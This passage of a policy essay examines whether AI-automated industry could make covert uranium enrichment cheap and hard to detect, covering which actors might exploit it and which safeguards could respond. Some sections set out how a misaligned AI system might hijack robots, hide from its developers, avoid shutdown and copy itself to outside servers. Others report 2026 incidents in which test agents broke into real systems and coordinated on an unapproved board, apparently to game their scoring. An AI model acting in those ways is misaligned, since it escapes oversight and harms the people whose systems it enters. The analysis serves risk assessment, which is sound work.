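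Richer organisations have also been slow. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from an American technology-policy group, says US intelligence and defence agencies still rely mainly on people to analyse images, after more than sixty years of trying to automate the work. It attributes the delay to the institutions and considers the technology ready. An inspectorate has better reasons than most to be cautious, because a false accusation could contribute to sanctions or an airstrike. Euratom tested its video tool at length before introducing it, and similar testing will probably delay other tools too.

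Other evidence suggests that detection could improve without a nuclear crisis to prompt it. Companies launch imaging satellites to sell the pictures, and armed forces want to find each other's weapons whether or not anybody is building a secret enrichment plant. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's argument that new technology is making it harder to protect nuclear forces by hiding them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes how vulnerable mobile missile launchers would be to an attacker that had accurate, current information on their positions. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by pimpale, suggests that AI could make very large fleets of surveillance satellites affordable. An industrial explosion that made factories cheap could also make satellites and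 sensors cheap.

The comparison with missiles is imperfect, because an enrichment plant is easier to find in one way and harder in another. A launcher moves, so an attacker must keep finding it, while a plant stays in one place and analysts can return to it for years. But a launcher has a distinctive shape, and a plant may look like any other building, in which case more pictures of its roof would add little.

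Secret weapons programmes would also have trouble adopting AI. The model includes an adoption delay only for detectors, but a weapons programme also has to secure its software, check the answers and persuade officials to trust them, with fewer outside experts and without admitting what the software is for. Montgomery's history of failed adoption applies to these programmes. A programme may still find AI easier to adopt than inspectors do, because it can accept errors that an international agency could not defend in public.

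How quickly detectors adopt AI matters less if there is little to detect. Better software can extract more from weak evidence, but a small centrifuge plant gives off so little that detectors could still have a poor chance of finding it even if they adopted every new AI tool immediately. Their chances would probably be much better against a programme that needed a reactor, a new mine or hundreds of tonnes of uranium a year.

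## Which actors could exploit cheap production?

Cheap production that is hard to detect would help some actors more than others, because different actors lack different things. A government that could build a bomb but chooses not to is in a very different position from an armed group that has nowhere to put a centrifuge, although Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list nuclear proliferation and nuclear terrorism together as a single risk of commercial innovation.

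| Actor | Main limit today | What automation might add | What would still hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically advanced states | Alliances, treaty commitments, fear of discovery | Speed and secrecy | The political cost if others find out |
| Weaker states | Skill, organisation and industry | The missing capacity | Foreign suppliers, interfering rulers |
| Firms | The law, and governments that can enforce it | Equipment made in their own factories | Having no territory |
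| Armed groups | Uranium, engineers, a safe place to work | Little, unless they control factories | Much the same, plus easier weapons to choose from |
| Misaligned AI systems | No control of physical industry | Production without human helpers | Time, concealment and motive |

### Advanced states

Several industrial countries developed centrifuges decades ago and never built a weapon, so something other than the price of enrichment stops them. Allison and Herzog borrow three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state can hedge, as many do now. It can hide, working in secret until it can present other governments with a finished arsenal. Or it can sprint, building as fast as possible and accepting that others may notice.

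Automation does little for a country rushing to build nuclear weapons if it already has a large enrichment plant. On Kemp's figures, a typical full-size Dutch plant could make enough material for about 15 weapons a week. An advanced country without such a plant would gain more. If automation cut its programme from five years to a year and a half, its allies would have much less time to persuade it to stop.

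A state that wants to hide its weapons program would gain mainly by being able to build a second, undeclared plant. Inspectors visit its declared sites and would probably notice if it diverted material there. They might never learn of a small plant that the country's own robots had built elsewhere.

Secrecy also affects states that have no such plant. Allison and Herzog suggest that when detection lags, governments may start to fear that their rivals are secretly building a bomb. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its neighbour has a hidden plant. A clean inspection report would lower that chance to 0.2 per cent if inspectors find 90 per cent of such plants, but only to 1.6 per cent if they find 20 per cent. An advanced state might then start its own programme because it could no longer rule out a secret one next door.

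### Weaker states

Weaker states have more often tried and failed. A rough calculation shows how automation might affect them differently from advanced states. Allison and Herzog's attempt rate implies half a secret programme a decade among about ten advanced states, which would produce 0.5 new nuclear-armed states a decade if every programme succeeded. If ten weaker states were equally likely to try, and succeeded at the same rate as the projects that Hymans dates to 1970 or later (three out of ten), they would add 0.15 a decade.

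The advanced states' success rate is already 100 per cent, so better engineering cannot raise the first figure, which changes only if more of them decide to try. The second could rise, but perhaps not by much, because at least four of Hymans's six failures may have had causes other than bad management. If AI had rescued the other two, five projects in ten would have succeeded and the weaker states would add 0.25. Doubling the advanced states' willingness to try would have five times as large an effect.

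That result depends on the assumption that only ten weaker states might try. With fifty, the two effects would be equal. AI could also increase the number, since a government that never considered building a bomb because it had no engineers might reconsider if it could buy a factory where AI did the engineering.

A government in that position would depend heavily on whoever sold it the factory. Its best hope might be a patron that leads in AI and could both supply the machines and shield it from sanctions. A poor state without a patron would have to import a conspicuous robotic complex and then defend it against countries with better weapons.

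Some weaker states might prefer a different weapon. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay by Choussat, suggests that a rogue government might turn to biological weapons as a deterrent if nuclear weapons were too hard to get. Demand for enrichment would then depend partly on how cheap AI made the alternatives.

### Armed groups

Choussat separates weapons that are expensive because they require expertise from those that are expensive because of their materials. AI labour can replace expertise. He worries more about biological weapons because some groups can already afford the other costs, mainly a laboratory and a starting sample. Even if expertise were free, a producer of nuclear weapons would still face what he calls "the irreducible physical costs of enrichment", as well as large-scale manufacturing.

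His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Aum had plenty of money, but its biological weapons failed because its members did not understand the organisms they were working with. A capable AI adviser might have corrected their mistakes, but it could not have supplied several tonnes of uranium or a plant to enrich it.

Choussat is right that the physical quantities are "irreducible", since one significant quantity takes at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium however good the machines are. The word fits the money less well, because a small plant might already be fairly cheap and automated industry would cut its cost further. A more lasting difference from biological weapons is that a small sample of a living organism can reproduce, while every extra gram of uranium-235 has to come from more ore.

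An armed group would therefore need long-term access to automated factories. If it rented them, the owner could see what it was making. A group that held territory could run its own factories, but its enemies would probably already be bombing that territory and would not need proof of an enrichment plant before hitting a factory.

An actor might also try to hijack someone else's robots. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. In their example, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where a million people live or work. They think organised groups could cause several mass-casualty events this way, but that only states could wage full-scale warfare.

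An attack like that could be over in hours, but enrichment takes months, and factory owners would notice in that time that their robots were doing something else. A group able to hijack machines on this scale could already use them as a weapon, so it would have little reason to spend a year enriching uranium for another.

### Firms

A company might have the factories, AI and money it needs but nowhere to put a secret plant, because every site it uses is in some government's territory. Officials there can demand its records, withdraw its licences, seize its property and imprison its directors. Armed groups have already accepted such risks, but a company's staff, lenders and shareholders mostly have not.

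The company could move to a country with weak enforcement. It would then need that country's government to protect it, and the government might want the material for itself. A project with the government's support would be a state programme run by a contractor, so the limits on states would apply.

Choussat thinks a company could escape these limits if it controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in every field. Such a company could, in his view, undermine its own government through persuasion and propaganda, or develop weapons powerful enough to challenge the state by force. If he is right, the risk of legal penalties would not restrain it.

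Such a firm might not want an enrichment plant, though. It would not need uranium to persuade people, and a secret nuclear programme would give officials a strong reason to raid the company before it could resist. Nuclear weapons would be more useful later, to deter the government from taking the company back. A few weapons might be enough, but the firm would have to survive long enough to make them.

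### What a misaligned AI system would need

Allison and Herzog's estimates exclude autonomous superintelligence with its own goals, which they treat as a different class of risk. Other work mentions nuclear weapons only briefly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control, and names biological, chemical "or other weapons". Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists "better nukes" among the new weapons that AI systems might make.

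To produce fissile material, a misaligned AI system would need control of industry, enough time, a way to stay hidden and a reason to prefer nuclear weapons to other means.

Controlling industry means controlling uranium, buildings, power and machines, along with robots or people to operate them. The AI system might hijack robots or hire people under false pretences. Using a government's own weapons programme could be easier. If officials had handed its management to AI agents whose goals differed from theirs, those agents would start with uranium, equipment and a security service keeping the work secret. They would still have to divert material while the state was watching them, or wait until it relied on them completely.

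Even a finished plant needs months to make enough material, and building one can take years. During that time, an AI system's developers might retrain it or shut it down. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that a system would be in no hurry once people had lost control, since they would probably never regain it. That is a fair point about extinction, but it weakens the case for secret enrichment, because a system that already had lasting control would have nobody left to hide from and little need for nuclear weapons. The system would have the strongest reason to want them before it took control, when it would also have the least time and the most need to hide.

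For a misaligned AI system, motive may be the hardest condition to meet. AI systems need power stations and data centres, which a nuclear explosion destroys along with people. A misaligned system could not catch a disease, so Choussat thinks it might choose a biological weapon that would be useless to most human actors. He expects such a system to copy itself to outside servers, gather money and computing power, and disable competing AI projects. Little of this requires fissile material. A system might still seek a few nuclear weapons to deter governments from attacking its computers. But deterrence works only if the governments know about the weapons, so the system would eventually have to give up its secrecy.

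### RAND's study of extinction

The American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His three-person team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

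Vermeer's team examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or the deliberate release of very powerful greenhouse gases. The team found nuclear war the least convincing threat. Vermeer writes that even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive because humans are so numerous and widely spread. The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens, and considered the greenhouse gases a real extinction threat, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

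The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three routes to nuclear war that RAND's team considered. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI might gain unauthorised control of the decisions. All three routes use existing weapons, so RAND's finding is evidence about launching today's arsenals but provides little evidence about whether an AI system could make fissile material.

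Making enough new weapons to change the finding would be a huge task. Doubling the world's arsenal, with one significant quantity of HEU in each new warhead, would take about 65 million SWU and 72,000 tonnes of natural uranium, which is a year and a half of world mine production. A system that could seize that much industry might more easily seize existing material. The world's separated plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities.

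According to the report, nuclear weapons could still support an attack with an engineered pathogen. The pathogen might not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres, which might take far fewer than 12,000 warheads.

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. A system trying to obtain fissile material would also need physical control and either helpers or robots, but it would not need the goal of extinction. The team deliberately excluded outcomes short of extinction, so its doubts about nuclear weapons do not apply to an AI system trying to bargain with governments or frighten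 them.

### Agents that broke into computers

AI agents have already acted without authorisation, but only through software. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

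Both cases are good evidence that agents can get into systems they should not enter, and the first shows that hundreds of them can work together. They are much weaker evidence about production. Producing uranium takes physical work as well as coordination, and a centrifuge that fails has to be rebuilt, whereas an agent that fails to break into one computer can try another within seconds at almost no cost.

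The incidents were also short compared with a nuclear programme. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's badly configured tests went back to April, so unauthorised activity can take months to discover. But building and running a production plant would have to stay hidden for longer than that, and a plant leaves physical as well as digital traces.

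The agents also didn't seem to be seeking power. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. This is still worrying, because it shows that a system can do serious damage for a trivial reason, but it doesn't suggest an interest in weapons.

If robots ran most factories, someone who broke into a factory's computers could change what it made. An incident like those of 2026 would then be better evidence about physical production than the 2026 incidents are.

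### Would a leading AI state gain most?

The United States and China have the leading AI developers, and both already have nuclear weapons. Cheaper fissile material would add little to American power because the United States has a very large stock. China has a much smaller stock, so it would gain more if it wanted a larger arsenal.

A lead in AI might matter more for its effect on other countries' arsenals. An AI Frontiers article on deterrence argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth, even without better robots. The article compares the cost of adding a weapon with the other side's cost of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI lowers the cost of the leader's interceptors to $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader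 has the advantage when defending. Together with satellites and underwater drones that could track launchers and submarines, cheaper interceptors might let one country disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

A state with that much power could try to stop others from producing fissile material by threatening them, bombing their plants or interfering with the AI they relied on. A reader of *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, the sequel to Choussat's essay, argues in a comment that whoever controlled the most capable AI could sabotage other nations' attempts to build their own, so dangerous AI might not spread by default. The reader also warns that this could lead to a totalitarian takeover. In a later piece, Choussat argues that even existing nuclear deterrents would protect countries without a comparable AI industry only for a time.

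A lead in AI could also increase demand for fissile material before it let anyone suppress production. AI Frontiers predicts that a country falling behind would consider building more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, which would need warheads. Cheap enrichment would help that country make the warheads but not hide the launchers, which is the harder problem if the leading country can track them.

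To stop a country that has no weapons yet, the leader in AI would have to find that country's plant, which would be difficult. Cheap interceptors do not help with that, and even much better sensors might miss a small centrifuge plant. If a secret programme took eighteen months, a one-year lead in AI might also disappear before the plant had finished production.

The leader might therefore attack larger targets instead, such as the robotic factories that could build the plant or the data centres that run those factories. These would be much easier to find, but most would be doing ordinary civilian work, and many of the countries attacked might never have planned to make a bomb.

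## What would restrain proliferation if production became cheap?

Bombing another country's factories might delay a weapons programme, but it would not remove its government's reasons for wanting a bomb. Those reasons would matter more if production were no longer difficult. Jenkins notes that American nuclear specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons.

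### Reducing demand

In the MIT News interview, Kemp favours reducing demand for nuclear weapons. Some states want them because they feel threatened, and he would try to reduce those threats. Others want status, and he would strengthen norms so that people vilify a leader who seeks the bomb instead of admiring him.

He cites the norm against chemical and biological weapons as a precedent. He argues that the few dictators who built chemical weapons became outcasts and eventually lost power, which discouraged imitators. But the United States and the Soviet Union also built large chemical arsenals without becoming outcasts, and the dictators' governments fell for many reasons. A nuclear weapon also offers a threatened ruler much more protection than a chemical one, so rulers would be more tempted to break a norm against it.

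North Korea shows how hard it can be to restrain a state. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, called the country's nuclear-armed status "absolute". Kemp himself thinks the hardest states to restrain are those with few foreign ties, those that believe they have made enemies of the superpowers, and those whose survival is at stake.

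Powerful countries could offer such states security assurances, which are promises to defend them or not to attack them. A country that promises to defend another may have to fight for it. Recent history has also made assurances harder to believe. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and its government fell in 2011 to a rebellion with Western air support. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia later broke. Kemp warned in 2014 that events in Ukraine and American support for the Arab Spring could lead other states to reconsider the value of nuclear weapons.

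If assurances did work, they could prevent more undetected attempts than better sensors would. In Allison and Herzog's model, the expected number of undetected attempts is proportional to how often states try. Halving the attempt rate under transformative AI would therefore cut the number expected over ten years from 0.40 to 0.20, while the model's large investment in detection would cut it only to 0.39. The exact figures are illustrative, but fewer attempts would mean fewer undetected ones however good the sensors are.

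Cheap production could also weaken today's restraint. Kemp thinks a world of states that can build weapons but don't is far better than one with more arsenals under military control. Montgomery suggests that an advanced state might deter others more by demonstrating its manufacturing capacity than by building a bomb. Such restraint works best when turning capacity into weapons takes long enough for neighbours to respond. If automation cut that time from years to months, neighbours would have less reason to wait.

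The Non-Proliferation Treaty still embodies the norm, but its members are divided. In May 2026 their review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped mentions of Iran's non-compliance and of concern about North Korea. They had also dropped a call for talks to replace New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals until it expired in February. Dropping that call matters for Kemp's proposal because he thinks a stronger norm would require the United States to seriously examine how useful its own arsenal is.

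The next NPT review is due in 2031, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026). In November, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*. The conference's failure released no state from its obligations, so it is weak evidence that members will leave the treaty.

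Norms restrain armed groups and AI systems much less than they restrain states. The norm against chemical weapons did not stop Aum Shinrikyo from releasing nerve gas in Tokyo. Norms may still discourage scientists, suppliers or host governments from helping such a group, but automation would reduce the need for scientists and suppliers. An AI system has no national reputation to protect. Developers can try to train a system to avoid weapons work, but that training may have failed in a misaligned system.

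### What is in force and what is only proposed

Governments could also try to limit the technology or monitor its use more closely. Some of these measures are in force, while others are only proposals.

| Target | In force by late 2026 | Suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Secret production | Safeguards in 190 states, 138 of which also have an Additional Protocol | A programme to develop detection tools and adopt them faster |
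| AI models | Companies' own safeguards and limits on releasing some models | International export controls on open-weight models |
| Factories | Export lists, and American controls on metal-printing equipment | Checks on buyers and machines that keep records for auditors |
| Uranium | Full procedures for purified uranium, and reports on mines under the Additional Protocol | Closer accounting, starting nearer the mine |

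The safeguards figures are for 2025 and come from Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, which summarises the IAEA's annual statement.

### A faster detection programme

Allison and Herzog propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative that would bring together governments, technology companies, the IAEA and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. It would award prizes and grants for inspection tools, develop new sensors and pay experts to look for routes to a bomb that existing monitoring would miss. Groups of volunteer states could try the tools before everyone adopted them. Allison and Herzog think public money is necessary because a few states pay for monitoring that benefits all, while AI companies can fund their progress from sales.

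Some of the arrangements this would require exist. WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates already supplies expertise through an IAEA support programme. About 1,000 people attended the symposium in November 2026 to discuss innovation and resilience, though such discussions do not give inspectors new powers.

Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, although nuclear companies might also face more intrusive inspections. The programme would help least where a plant emits almost nothing or a government keeps inspectors out. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in September that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026). They had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant.

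Inspectors can lose track of even a declared plant. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but military attacks prevented the visit. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

Some improvements to safeguards need no new technology. States with little or no nuclear activity can have a small quantities protocol, which reduces their safeguards obligations. The original version of the protocol limits the IAEA so much that the agency cannot reach a credible conclusion about the state. Four countries took steps to amend their protocols in 2025, and 11 still had the original version. The lighter rules made more sense when a country without a nuclear industry needed many years to build one, but automated factories could shorten that time.

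### Limits on AI models

Allison and Herzog expect that when AI improves very quickly, limiting its spread would do more than improving detection. In the version of their model that includes opportunism, slowing AI from the transformative to the disruptive rate cuts the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years from 1.44 to 0.36, while a large investment in detection cuts it only to 0.90. The model does not test whether any actual policy could slow AI progress that much.

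Allison and Herzog's proposals include restrictions on model weights, the numbers a trained model uses to produce its answers. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it without the developer's help. The two want the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, to cover open-weight models that somebody could adapt for proliferation. They wrote in 2025 that AI had no dedicated international framework.

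Lackner and Kara warn that malicious users can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models, and some developers may never install adequate ones. They therefore expect nuclear-security organisations to bear most of the responsibility for protection, and recommend regular informal meetings with AI developers. Their advice concerns theft and sabotage, but limits on using open models to produce weapons material would have the same weakness.

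Governments and developers in every country with leading models would have to cooperate. Universities and small companies would lose models they could study, adapt and run privately. Countries that distrust American or Chinese companies would lose a way to avoid depending on them.

One release anywhere could undo the restriction, because nobody can recall every copy. Suppose five developers stay outside an agreement, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of publishing a comparable model within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if only one developer stays outside. An incomplete agreement would therefore mainly delay a release.

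Limits on models would also do little to restrain states that can already develop centrifuges without AI. The limits would matter more for badly organised states that needed AI agents to run a programme. They might also help against a misaligned system, because developers have a better chance of shutting it down if all its copies are on computers they control.

### Checks on automated factories

Acton describes three strategies governments have used for sensitive nuclear technology. They can develop it and refuse to share it, sell it under conditions, or avoid developing it and encourage others to do the same. The first and third would be hard to sustain for factories that also made cars and medicines, so conditional sales seem more realistic.

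Uranium enrichment plants in the United States and France use Urenco centrifuges under a "black box" arrangement, which prevents the operators from learning classified design details. A company selling robotic factories could similarly keep control of important software, check who its customers are and require records of what the factories make. Allison and Herzog suggest designing manufacturing machines so that they can be audited.

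Montgomery recommends export controls on specialised 3D printers that can make large, complex parts, along with better monitoring of how buyers use exported technology. He thinks the cheapest gains may come from helping countries that have adopted the new technology but still have weak export controls.

Honest customers might dislike these conditions. Production records can reveal trade secrets, and a seller that controls the software could shut down a customer's factory during a political dispute. Countries might respond by building their own factories, much as the United States encouraged some to want their own enrichment plants when it stopped taking enrichment orders in the 1970s. Montgomery warns that restricting equipment may also signal its strategic value and make governments want it more. Exporters might keep more influence by continuing to sell, because they can monitor buyers that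 depend on their supplies.

Factories that build more factories would also be hard to track through checks on customers. If one purchased factory became two after a year and the number kept doubling, there would be 32 after five years, and 31 of them would never have been sold. Records would therefore have to cover each new factory as well as the original sale.

A government that owned the factories could order its engineers to remove the record-keeping. Customer checks would therefore restrain companies, and states that still needed foreign supplies, more than they would restrain a self-sufficient industrial power. A factory owner could also use the records to detect that hijacked robots were making something unexpected, unless the hijacker also controlled the records.

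### Closer accounting for uranium

Acton explains that enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so inspectors can check whether any is missing by comparing the amount entering a plant with the amount leaving it.

In practice, uranium accounts are never exact. A country with eight large power reactors needs about 2,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year. An error of 0.3 per cent in its accounts would be 6 tonnes, about enough to make one significant quantity of HEU. Closer accounting could reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it.

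IAEA member states could agree to start full safeguards procedures nearer the mine, and mining companies would then have to pay for more measurements and reports. Fertiliser makers would be harder to include, since most of their 400 or so plants worldwide don't recover uranium. Inspectors would probably learn more by checking whether a plant had uranium recovery equipment than by measuring the uranium in every load of rock.

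Closer accounting would help a government notice a company diverting uranium. If the government itself were diverting it, outside inspectors would have to check its figures. Neither governments nor inspectors could account for uranium from a mine or plant they did not know about, so they would still have to search for such sites.

### Punishment and unclaimed plants

Acton says people often compare safeguards to burglar alarms, because they can expose a weapons programme but cannot physically stop it. Detecting a programme may not lead anyone to act. Grossi reported in November 2026 that North Korea had started building another extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. Satellites revealed the work, but sanctions did not stop it, and inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009.

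The IAEA's Board of Governors has referred Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council, as US Energy Secretary Chris Wright noted in a speech reported by Dünya. A referral allows the Council to respond, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment as well as its size. Suppose other governments have a 10 per cent chance of finding a plant, a 30 per cent chance of then identifying its owner, and a 50 per cent chance of then punishing the owner. The overall chance of punishment is only 1.5 per cent. If the penalty matched Kemp's rough estimate of $360 billion for the sanctions on Iran, the expected cost would still be $5.4 billion, or 270 times his low estimate of the cost of a small plant.

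Even a small risk of sanctions might worry a government that trades a lot. But a leader who thinks a bomb is necessary for survival will compare the sanctions with the danger of having no bomb, not with the price of a plant. Sanctions would have even less effect on an armed group or a misaligned AI system, unless the sanctions cut off something it needed.

The owner could be hard to identify if robots ran the plant and nobody claimed it. The plant's location would at least show which government was accountable for it. That government might own the plant and deny owning it, or it might not have known what a company or an AI system was doing.

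Investigators could trace the uranium, machinery, electricity contracts and computer records, but they would need access and time. The IAEA took two years to trace a few grams of unexplained uranium in Syria, and an enrichment plant could produce enough material for a weapon in less time.

Other governments could hold the host government responsible in every case. This would encourage it to search its own territory, but would also punish a government that had been deceived. Accepting ignorance as an excuse would be fairer to that government, but would encourage others to run their programmes through companies they claimed not to control.

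No one would need to identify the plant's owner to close it and secure its uranium. A cooperative host could quickly allow both, while a hostile one might resist by force. If a misaligned AI system ran the plant, the system's developers would also have to find it and shut it down, or it might start production again elsewhere.
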